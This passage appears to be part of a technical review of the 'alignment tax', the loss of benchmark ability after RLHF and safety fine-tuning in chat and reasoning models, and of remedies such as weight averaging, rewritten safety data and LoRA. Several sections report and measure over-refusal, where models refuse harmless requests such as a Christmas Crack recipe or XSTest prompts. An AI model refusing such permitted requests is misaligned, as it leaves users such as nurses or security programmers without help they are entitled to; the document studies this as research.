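RLHF lowered the SQuADv2 score by almost 18 points and the translation score by about 13. The last column shows the remedy, which adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

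$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The new term rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text, $z$, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. With $\gamma = 27.8$, the model regained all the performance it had lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of what it had lost on DROP and translation. Raters liked its answers about as much as before. Mixing in the pretraining text doubled the training time.

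A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. In a smaller model with 1.3 billion weights, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, but the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered. One reason may be that the penalty only covers the prompts used in RLHF, which are much less varied than pretraining text. It discourages the model from changing how it answers customers' requests, but does not directly discourage changes in how it handles other text, such as French newspapers.

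Safety data can't have caused these losses, because InstructGPT had no harmlessness training, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

Bai and colleagues collected one set of human preferences for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and used both in RLHF on models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. The small models' average score on seven benchmarks fell, which Bai and colleagues describe as a severe alignment tax. The average scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion weights rose when the prompt contained no solved examples and stayed level when it contained some.

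That pattern suggests that the large models gained little new knowledge from RLHF. A pretrained model may not treat a question as something to answer unless the prompt includes a few solved examples. RLHF trains the model to answer without them, so its advantage disappears once the examples are included. The results on code fit this explanation. RLHF improved the Python scores of the larger models, but a suitable prompt without RLHF did slightly better.

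Something other than size may explain the difference between small and large models. Bai and colleagues collected their human feedback on answers from models with 52 billion weights. A model of that size was learning from answers much like its own, while a small model was learning from preferences about text it would rarely have written. If forgetting grows with the distance from a model's own answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, the small models should have lost more general ability.

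Large losses from preference training can also occur in later, better-tuned work. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a drop of about 12.3 percentage points on SuperNI, a broad collection of language tasks, in one of its reinforcement learning runs. Scoring different kinds of query differently reduced the drop, and so did rewarding relevant answers.

### Averaging the weights before and after training

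Developers can also reduce the tax after training has finished. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, average the weights of the model before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with its weights afterwards, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

If a weight was 0.40 before and 0.50 after, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 sets it to 0.45. The method needs no further training and no pretraining data.

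A simple calculation shows why this can be a good trade-off. Suppose that $\theta_0$ is the best point for general ability and $\theta$ the best point for the reward, and that both losses rise as the square of the distance from their best point. Moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$ causes $\alpha^2$ of the damage and brings $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the benefit. Moving halfway therefore causes 25% of the damage and brings 75% of the benefit. Real losses don't follow these formulas exactly, but the last part of the move often does the most damage for the least benefit.

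Lin and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on ordinary conversations and then used a form of RLHF called rejection sampling, with the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and translation. Its common sense improved at first and then declined too.

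Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and several other methods. All of these reduced the tax, but also the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them, and it beat KL penalties of three strengths. Mixing in pretraining text, the remedy Ouyang and colleagues used, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suspect that the text they replayed, about 400 million tokens, was too small a sample of the 1.2 trillion tokens in pretraining to protect every ability.

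The results also varied by layer. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first third of the network and kept the trained weights everywhere else, both the reward and the benchmark scores went up. They suggest that early layers represent basic features of language that every task needs, such as the meanings of words. Combining two models that learned these features somewhat differently can offset the mistakes of each. A refined version of the method therefore uses a separate $\alpha$ for each third of the network.

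The table shows how the refined version affected two public chat models with about 7 billion weights, both trained with DPO. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | French to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| with averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
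| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| with averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but by less than 1.5 points. The comparison leaves out scores from before DPO, so it doesn't show how far averaging reversed the loss of ability. Lin and colleagues say that averaging doesn't reverse it completely.

They recommend an average $\alpha$ of 0.2, which they found reduces the tax without lowering the reward. In the formula as printed, that keeps only a fifth of the change made by RLHF, and it would be surprising if so little were enough to maintain the reward. The result would make more sense if 0.2 were the original model's share.

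### What a lower score can mean

A benchmark score falls if a model no longer knows the answers. It also falls if the model knows an answer but declines to give it, or gives it in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Suppose that a model could answer a share $a$ of the questions correctly, that it refuses a share $r$ of them at random, and that the program fails to recognise a share $f$ of the correct answers it does give. Its score is

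$$\text{score} = a\,(1-r)(1-f)$$

If a model that answers 80% of questions correctly starts refusing 5% of questions at random after safety fine-tuning, its score falls to 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, even though it has lost no knowledge. If the scoring program also fails to recognize 3% of the remaining correct answers, the score falls to 73.7%. Someone who looked only at the total might conclude that training had destroyed about 6 points of knowledge.

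Researchers can detect the refusals by scoring only the questions that the model answered. In the first case it still gets 80% of those right. But this check works only if the refusals are random. Otherwise, the score on the answered questions can change even though the model knows as much as before. If it refused 5% of the questions, all of which it would have got wrong, it would still score 80% overall but 84% on the rest. If it refused 5% that it would have got right, it would score 75% overall and 79% on the rest.

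A correct answer can lose marks because of its format. SQuADv2 and DROP use a score called F1, which rewards words shared with the expected answer and penalises extra ones. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "It was people aged 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its seven words match, so its F1 is 0.6. Chat training teaches models to answer in sentences like this. Ouyang and colleagues also cut off each answer at its first line break, so a model that began with an introductory line would have scored nothing.

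Their results on DROP are a clear case of this kind of loss. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the version that had been through SFT scored 15.8. With a few examples, they scored 35.3 and 35.9. The examples can't have taught the model to read, so it must have kept most of its ability after SFT. SFT had changed what the model did when the prompt didn't show the expected form of answer.

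The losses from RLHF are harder to explain away, because they persist even when the model is given solved examples. The paper reports scores with examples for the largest model on eight tests. Five of these required the model to write something, and RLHF lowered its score on all five, by 7 to 18 points. In the other three, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to fixed options, so it couldn't refuse or phrase the answer badly. On those, the score fell by 3 points on HellaSwag, didn't change on a test of whether reviews are positive, and rose by 10 points on RTE. RLHF evidently did more damage to how the model writes its answers than to its ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. That is still a loss of ability that users would notice, for example when they ask for a translation.

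Scoring by probabilities also has problems. Bai and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probabilities on fewer answers, so a rigid test may offer only options the model would hardly ever write. When they gave their models sentences such as "The CEO was a" to complete, the models trained with RLHF were less than a tenth as likely as the others to continue with a gendered word, so the measurement of gender bias was mostly noise. Askell and colleagues found that changing the format of the Lambada test affected the scores far more than their prompt did.

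Small differences in scores may also be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on a test with $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. One of the tests Ouyang and colleagues used has only 104 questions, so a score of 80% on it has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also warn that when the leading models' scores on a benchmark are close together, the choice of prompt can matter as much as the gap between two models.

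### Adding safety data to a fixed amount of general data

To measure how safety data affects general ability, researchers need to vary the amount of it and keep everything else the same. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023) by fine-tuning six versions of the pretrained model. Each was trained on about 900,000 helpfulness examples plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples, so safety data made up at most about a tenth of the mix.

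Meta's researchers scored the answers with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score rose markedly and the worst answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed constant. The researchers suggest this was because they already had so much helpfulness data.

The experiment is well controlled, but it measures only part of what the tax is said to include. The helpfulness reward model would have detected widespread refusals, because it gives them low scores. It gave 0.20 out of 1 to a refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run. But a chat model could get worse at arithmetic or forget some history without its helpfulness score falling. The experiment shows that safety data need not make a chat model less pleasing to its users, but it doesn't show what happens to exam scores.

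Individual answers changed much more than the average. One prompt asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. With 1% or 10% of the safety data, the model supplied jokes and added a warning not to hurt anyone, and the helpfulness reward was about 0.65. With 25%, it declined, explained that roasts should be respectful, and offered some milder jokes, and the reward fell to 0.48. With all the safety data, it only declined and advised the user to keep the jokes kind, and the reward fell to 0.38.

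Bai and colleagues ran a related experiment on reward models. When they increased the weight of the harmlessness data in the loss from 1 to 10, accuracy at identifying the more helpful of two answers fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Reward models trained on harmlessness data alone picked the more helpful answer much less often than chance, because they had learned to favour the answer that reveals less, which is usually the less helpful one.

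Larger models also have an advantage among chat models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a model with 8 billion weights needed a larger proportion of safety data than one with 70 billion to become comparably safe. The smaller model was also harder to train to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Small models therefore need more safety data, and each example harms them more.

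### How often models refuse harmless requests

In the Llama 2 experiment, the versions trained with more safety data refused harmless requests more often. Meta's researchers measured this with a classifier trained to detect refusals. Even the version trained with all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, or one in 2,000. At that rate, random refusals would lower a benchmark score from 80% to 79.96%.

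False refusals were much more common on 210 borderline prompts that the researchers had written to look harmful. One was a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. The model had trouble with words that often occur in unsafe text, such as "bomb", whatever they meant in the sentence.

Recent models still refuse some harmless requests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning blocks more than 95% of unsafe prompts on two benchmarks but also causes false refusals. In its example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused a harmless request from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous. Lu and colleagues found that two of their models refused at least 20% of such prompts.

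Rates of 0.05% and 20% are compatible because they refer to different prompts. If 1% of ordinary requests resemble harmful ones and a model refuses 20% of those, it refuses 0.2% of ordinary requests. Most users would rarely see a false refusal, but a nurse who asks about overdoses or a programmer who works on computer security would see many more, since a large share of their questions would resemble harmful ones.

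The way developers produce safe answers also affects the rate. Meta's researchers generated some of theirs by instructing the model to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. When they did this for harmless requests as well, the model performed worse and refused more often. Even on harmful requests, the method sometimes turned a good answer into a vague one full of generic concerns. They therefore used it only for harmful requests, and kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

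### Which training causes which loss

Developers of current open models still use safety data as a modest part of a large mix. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion weights on the data mix from Olmo 3, an open model. Safety examples made up 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations used for SFT (7%) and 26,000 of the 270,000 preference pairs used for DPO (10%). Every model received the same mix, so the experiment can't show how much general ability, if any, the models lost because of the safety examples.

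Tice and colleagues tried changing the pretraining text instead. They added invented documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the text. Before any fine-tuning, models trained with these documents chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for models trained without them. The average score on seven benchmarks fell by at most 4 points.

The experiments with safety data alone, described earlier, had mixed results. The refusal training that Shi and colleagues used as a baseline barely lowered their benchmark average. In Sun and colleagues' tests, safety data alone made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at following instructions, but the loss was larger when they mixed in general data. This model had already been through careful post-training, and it seems to have lost ability from further SFT whether or not the new examples concerned safety.

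The loss also depends on the starting model. In experiments by Niu and colleagues, DPO on safety preferences reduced the general ability of Llama 3 8B Instruct far more than that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A figure for the safety tax therefore applies only to the model and training method tested.

In these experiments, over-refusal is the loss most firmly linked to safety data. Meta's researchers changed only the amount of safety data in the Llama 2 experiment, and false refusals rose as they added more. The large declines in reading comprehension and translation come from SFT and preference training in general, because they occurred in InstructGPT without any harmlessness training. The losses in OpenLLaMA-3B could come from safety data or from preference training in general, since Lin and colleagues trained it on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences together.

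The evidence suggests that a small share of safety data does little harm to a chat model's exam scores when the rest of the training data is plentiful and good. This is partly an inference, because Meta's researchers varied the safety data but did not report exam scores for the six versions, and most studies that did report them also varied something else.

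## How much ability reasoning models lose

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers often make one by training a chat model further on difficult problems, which tends to undo some of its earlier safety training. They can repeat the safety training, but this may remove much of the reasoning ability they added. Reported losses in average test scores range from zero to 39 percentage points. The losses depend heavily on who wrote the safety examples and on how much of the network the training could change.

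### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *Safety Tax* and measured it in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, going through the data five times. This took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors.

The experiment compared two sets of responses. In the first, called DirectRefusal, every response contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second came from SafeChain, a public dataset whose responses begin by reasoning at length about the request. AIME24 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, GPQA has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

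| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| with short refusals | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| with long reasoned responses | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning the reasoning model on short refusals almost eliminated its harmful answers, but left it scoring below the chat model it came from. Fine-tuning it on long responses instead lowered its score by 7.1 points and only halved the harmful answers.

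The 7.1-point figure is uncertain. The drop on AIME24 from 40% to 30% amounts to only three problems, and the standard error of a 40% score on 30 problems is about 9 points. The average weights each test equally, so those three problems account for 3.3 of the 7.1 points. The model also got 14 fewer questions right on GPQA and 21 fewer on MATH500, which is better evidence that some loss occurred.

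Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models built from the same Qwen model, using only GPQA. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained one of them to imitate its large reasoning model, R1.

| Model | GPQA: original | GPQA: short refusals | GPQA: long responses | Harmful: original | Harmful: short refusals | Harmful: long responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
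| LIMO-32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

After safety training with long responses, LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer. Huang and colleagues describe such losses as a trade-off between reasoning and safety, but here the training must have damaged the model's reasoning in some way that didn't depend on its becoming safer.

### Why SafeChain found no loss

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SafeChain* that their dataset makes models safer and preserves their reasoning. They trained two smaller DeepSeek models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on it. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same instructions with responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model that doesn't write out long reasoning. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench test programming, and the last column gives the share of safe replies to harmful requests.

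| Model and training | MATH-500 | AIME24 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Safe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, original | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| with SafeChain | 83.6 | 33.3 | 63.4 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| with GPT-3.5 responses | 79.4 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| R1-8B, original | 86.6 | 16.7 | 45.1 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| with SafeChain | 83.2 | 43.3 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 |
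| with GPT-3.5 responses | 70.0 | 16.7 | 51.2 | 17.4 | 98.1 |

Jiang and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples, 55% of them harmless requests, whereas Huang and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues also used a learning rate one-fifth as high and went through the data twice instead of five times. The SafeChain responses they used to train R1-7B and R1-8B came from a larger model in the same DeepSeek family.

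Huang and colleagues' own results suggest that the last difference matters. After training on the SafeChain examples, their DeepSeek model answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly, while the other two models answered 14 and 16 fewer. They suspect that training data reduces a model's ability less when it is similar to what the model already writes. But the DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers also fell by only 8.6 points, so it may have lost little ability because the training had little effect on it overall.

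Some of the SafeChain results are mostly noise. On AIME24, R1-7B lost two problems and R1-8B gained eight. The large gains on HumanEval are also questionable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, point out that a common scoring program begins each answer with a sentence that introduces the finished code. This lowers a reasoning model's score by making it skip its thinking, but raises a heavily safety-trained model's score by keeping it from refusing. They removed the sentence from their own tests and suspect that it distorted the SafeChain results.

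Training on SafeChain data can preserve reasoning in some models, but not in all. Fu and colleagues later trained five models on it. R1-8B, one of the two models in the original study, fell from 73.0 to 69.5 on an average of five reasoning tests, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, lost 12.7 points. Qwen3-8B lost nothing, but its share of harmful answers rose from 27.3% to 34.0%. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also reports that SafeChain data lowered reasoning scores, particularly on AIME problems.

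The comparison with GPT-3.5 is more informative, because the instructions were the same in both sets. Training on short responses from GPT-3.5 cut R1-7B's LiveCodeBench score from 39.3% to 14.5%, while training on long ones from a related model left it unchanged. More than half of these instructions were harmless, so the model was also learning to give short answers to ordinary requests. But the short responses also made the model much safer, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the style of the data from its effect on safety.

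### Models that think less

Reasoning models can be much safer when they skip their chain of thought. When Jiang and colleagues made R1-7B begin its reply with an empty chain of thought, safe replies on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7% without further training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in Qwen3 models, which let users turn thinking on or off. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights.

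Safety training could therefore make a model both safer and worse at mathematics by teaching it to think briefly. DirectRefusal seems likely to do this, since all 1,000 of its examples contain the same six-word thought.

Refusals may also lower the scores. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that models fully fine-tuned on DirectRefusal often refuse to answer programming questions. The lower scores in *Safety Tax* may therefore reflect both lost ability and refusals to answer questions the model could still solve. The paper doesn't count refusals on its reasoning tests.

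### Rewriting the safety data

If unfamiliar writing causes the damage, developers could have the model rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on it. There is a mathematical reason to expect this to help. SFT pushes the correct token's score up by $1-p$, as explained earlier, and pushes every other token's score down by that token's own probability.

Suppose a model starts its thoughts with "Okay" 70% of the time. If it writes its own training data, 70% of the examples push "Okay" up by 0.3 and the other 30% push it down by 0.7. The average push is

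$$0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$$

so at the start of training, the model's habits stay as they are. If another model wrote the data and never begins with "Okay", every example pushes the word down by 0.7. The training then changes a habit that has nothing to do with safety.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach mainly on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. The model rephrased the reasoning and final response in each safety example. A filter restored the original text when a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the task. They then trained separate models on the original and rewritten data with the same settings, using three datasets of about 1,000 examples each, and averaged the scores from four reasoning tests and from three safety tests.

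| Training data | Reasoning: original data | Reasoning: rewritten data | Safe replies: original data | Safe replies: rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and gave safe replies 38.3% of the time. Rewriting the DirectRefusal dataset cut the loss in reasoning from 39.3 points to 9.1 with little change in safety. Most of the loss remained after rewriting the STAR-1 dataset.

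Scores on one of the four tests, MMLU-Pro, don't measure knowledge alone. Most of its questions have ten options, so guessing would score roughly 10%, yet the model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3%. Many of its answers must have been missing, unfinished or in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Xie and colleagues limited thoughts and answers to 5,000 tokens in total, which may have cut some answers short.

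As the number of original DirectRefusal examples grew from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like those it gave before training. This correlation is weak evidence about the cause, because refusing to answer a problem would lower both accuracy and similarity to the earlier answers.

In a second series, the researchers kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. This is better evidence because they changed the data directly. But rewriting also replaces one fixed thought with hundreds of different ones, so variety could explain part of the gain. Accuracy with 600 original examples also seems to differ between the two series (16.4% in one, 29.0% in the other), which suggests that results vary a lot between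 runs.

The same method worked on s1.1-32B. The model's reasoning average fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 60.1 with the rewritten version. The run on the original data nearly repeats Huang and colleagues' main experiment in *Safety Tax*, with the same model, dataset, learning rate and number of passes. Both runs reduced reasoning ability. The loss on GPQA was similar, at 23 to 25 points, but the loss on MATH500 was 18 points in this run and 43 in *Safety Tax*, so the size of the loss depended on details of the training run or the scoring.

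Xie and colleagues also found that very little data is enough to teach refusal. Training on ten examples raised the share of safe replies from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. But the models trained on ten examples answered only 30% to 52% of the prompts in XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while the original model answered all of them. The model trained on all 959 R1-ACT examples, which include harmless requests, answered 81%.

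### Concentrating on the tokens that matter

A model still loses some ability when it trains on safety data it wrote itself. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model answers harmful requests under an instruction to refuse, a classifier removes unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest. Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to the equal weight that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every token. If the first ten tokens of a 500-token response determine whether the model refuses, 98% of the terms in the training loss concern something else.

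To find which tokens matter for safety, the researchers compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy told to be safe, using the original model's replies to 500 harmful requests. The two differed most at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks, such as those around a title. After ThinkSafe training, the model used several of these opening words less often, but the formatting marks still led it towards harmful answers.

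Their alternative, on-policy self-distillation, uses the copy instructed to be safe as the teacher, so it depends on the instruction making that copy safe. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe reply into a safe one.

Averaged over the five models, their results were:

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.3 |
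| SFT on SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| SFT on self-written data (ThinkSafe) | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89.7 | 67.9 |

The safety score counts both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The 0.4-point loss in reasoning combines larger changes in opposite directions. The average score fell by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH500, and rose by 3.4 on HumanEval, where the problem with the scoring program may apply. Most of the loss in mathematics came from the smallest model, whose MATH500 score fell from 75.7 to 64.1. The two models with 8 billion weights lost 0.6 and 1.6 points on that test.

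### Changing less of the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the crude DirectRefusal data and restricted the training instead. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original table of weights, $W$, and adds a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling number. If $W$ is a 5,000 by 5,000 table, it holds 25 million weights. With rank $r = 1$, the correction has only 10,000 trainable numbers and can change the layer's output in only one direction.

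The reason for trying this was earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls refusal. Full fine-tuning of a model with 14 billion weights typically changed each table of weights along 40 to 100 directions. Most of that change was probably unnecessary for safety and could interfere with reasoning.

LoRA made three DeepSeek models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and kept their reasoning in mathematics, science and programming close to the original level. A rank of 1 was enough. There were some small losses, mainly in the largest model on AIME and programming, while the smallest model improved slightly. In the 14-billion-weight model, changing only the middle third of the layers worked almost as well as changing all of them.

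A mathematical analysis of a simple linear model supports the idea. If safety needs fewer directions than the rank allows, the loss on the old task is at most about

$$C \times \frac{\text{spare directions}}{\text{directions that the old ability uses}}$$

where $C$ is the loss of a model that has forgotten the task completely. With a rank of 4, a safety task that needs one direction and an ability spread evenly over 100, the limit is 3% of $C$. Full fine-tuning in the same model forgets the old task entirely, but only if training continues until nothing more changes. In directions where the safety data contain only faint noise, at 1% of the strength of the signal, forgetting is 10,000 times slower than learning. A short training run would leave most of the old ability in place, so the theorem overstates what full fine-tuning does in practice.

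LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and ability when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried it on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without reasoning training. They suggest that following instructions uses fewer directions than reasoning does. But this model was also much smaller than the other models, which could explain the result instead.

Xie and colleagues applied a compressed form of LoRA to s1.1-7B with the original DirectRefusal data, and the model became no safer. Five of its eight scores match the untrained model's to the last decimal, so the training may not have taken effect. They also used a lower learning rate than Xue and Mirzasoleiman, so the result may not be a failed replication. With the rewritten data, the same procedure raised safe replies from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2.

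Latif and colleagues make 30 copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, score each copy for safety and helpfulness, and move the model towards the changes that scored well. To limit the overall change, they also pull the weights back towards their starting values. With only 30 training prompts, this method made VibeThinker-3B safer and largely preserved its accuracy in mathematics, but they tested it on no other model.

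### Rewarding safe reasoning

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train on safety, mathematics and programming at the same time. After a short round of SFT on 100 prompts, the model earns separate rewards on harmful requests for assessing the danger in its reasoning, keeping the whole response free of harmful content, giving an answer that agrees with its reasoning, and offering useful advice in that answer. When the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, the method removes the conflicting part, as in the projection methods described earlier.

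Only the rewards for the general tasks are strictly verifiable, because a program can check a number or run code. GPT-4o, another language model, scores the safety rewards using guidelines written for each prompt, though the paper calls those rewards verifiable too.

The next table gives the average score of three DeepSeek models on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The two right-hand columns show results for simpler training methods that the researchers ran for comparison.

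| Model size | Original | SAVeR² | GRPO with one safety reward | SFT on STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 44.21 | 43.45 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 61.75 | 61.46 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 72.49 | 68.70 |

SAVeR² left the averages almost unchanged, and the average safety score of the 7-billion-weight model rose from 44.0 to 92.8. But the same model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, although Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the tax. Projection and the general training data both seem to help, though neither has a large effect. The model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench without projection, and 2.5 and 3.6 points lower without the general data.

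The model also refused many more harmless requests. The version with the headline safety scores refused an average of 47.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 4.7% before safety training. A version that was also trained on harmless requests refused 22.3%, but its safety scores were slightly lower.

### Is safety or the training method to blame?

The very large losses in reasoning ability come from a crude method of safety training. After training on versions of the same DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B gave safe replies at least 96% of the time, whether its reasoning score fell by 39 points, fell by 9 or rose by 1. The runs differed in the wording of the examples and the number of weights that training could change. These results don't support the word "inevitably" in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which defines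 the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause.

Better data alone doesn't guarantee a small loss. *Beyond SFT* found that training on STAR-1 kept reasoning close to its original level. With the same dataset, Sun and colleagues measured losses of 2.5 to 4.7 points, and Xie and colleagues measured a loss of 17 points. The starting models and training settings must account for much of the difference.

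The safety content itself may still cause a smaller loss. Most of the better methods leave models a few points worse on some tests, especially small models, and several make models refuse harmless requests. To test whether the safety content causes the remaining loss, researchers could train the same model on harmless questions with equally short, uniform answers. If it lost as much mathematical ability, the refusals would not be the cause. The GPT-3.5 comparison in *SafeChain* comes close to this test, but it mixes harmless and harmful requests.

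### Frontier models

Huang and colleagues' method also differs from what developers of large models describe. They used SFT on harmful requests alone, after reasoning training had finished, and they caution that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's report on R1, which they quote, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining reasoning. Beam's developers likewise gave safety tasks a 5% weight in a much broader mix.

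The largest model in these experiments is R1 itself, with 671 billion weights. Sun and colleagues trained it with SAVeR² on 15,000 examples, and its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. The loss is small but probably not due to chance, because the exam has more than 12,000 questions. Their main comparison for this model doesn't include mathematics or programming, the abilities that fell most in smaller models.

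Developers of closed frontier models seldom publish scores from before and after safety training. They also usually mix safety data into several stages of training, so there may be no single checkpoint that shows what the model could do without it. Outside researchers can't run the comparison because the companies have never released the weights of the earlier versions.

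## How training on unfamiliar facts causes hallucination

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to state things it doesn't know. If a training answer contains an unknown claim (a factual claim the model could not recall before the training), the model can lower its loss by confidently producing a claim of the right kind, whether or not it has any basis for the details. According to the hypothesis, it then does the same when users ask about other unfamiliar subjects, and so it hallucinates.

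John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this idea in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off it. If a training question is about the genre of Star Wars and the graph already contains the answer, the model learns only to give correct answers. But if the question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph doesn't contain it, training on the correct answer ("Solo") teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact. The people who write training answers usually can't tell which facts the model already has.

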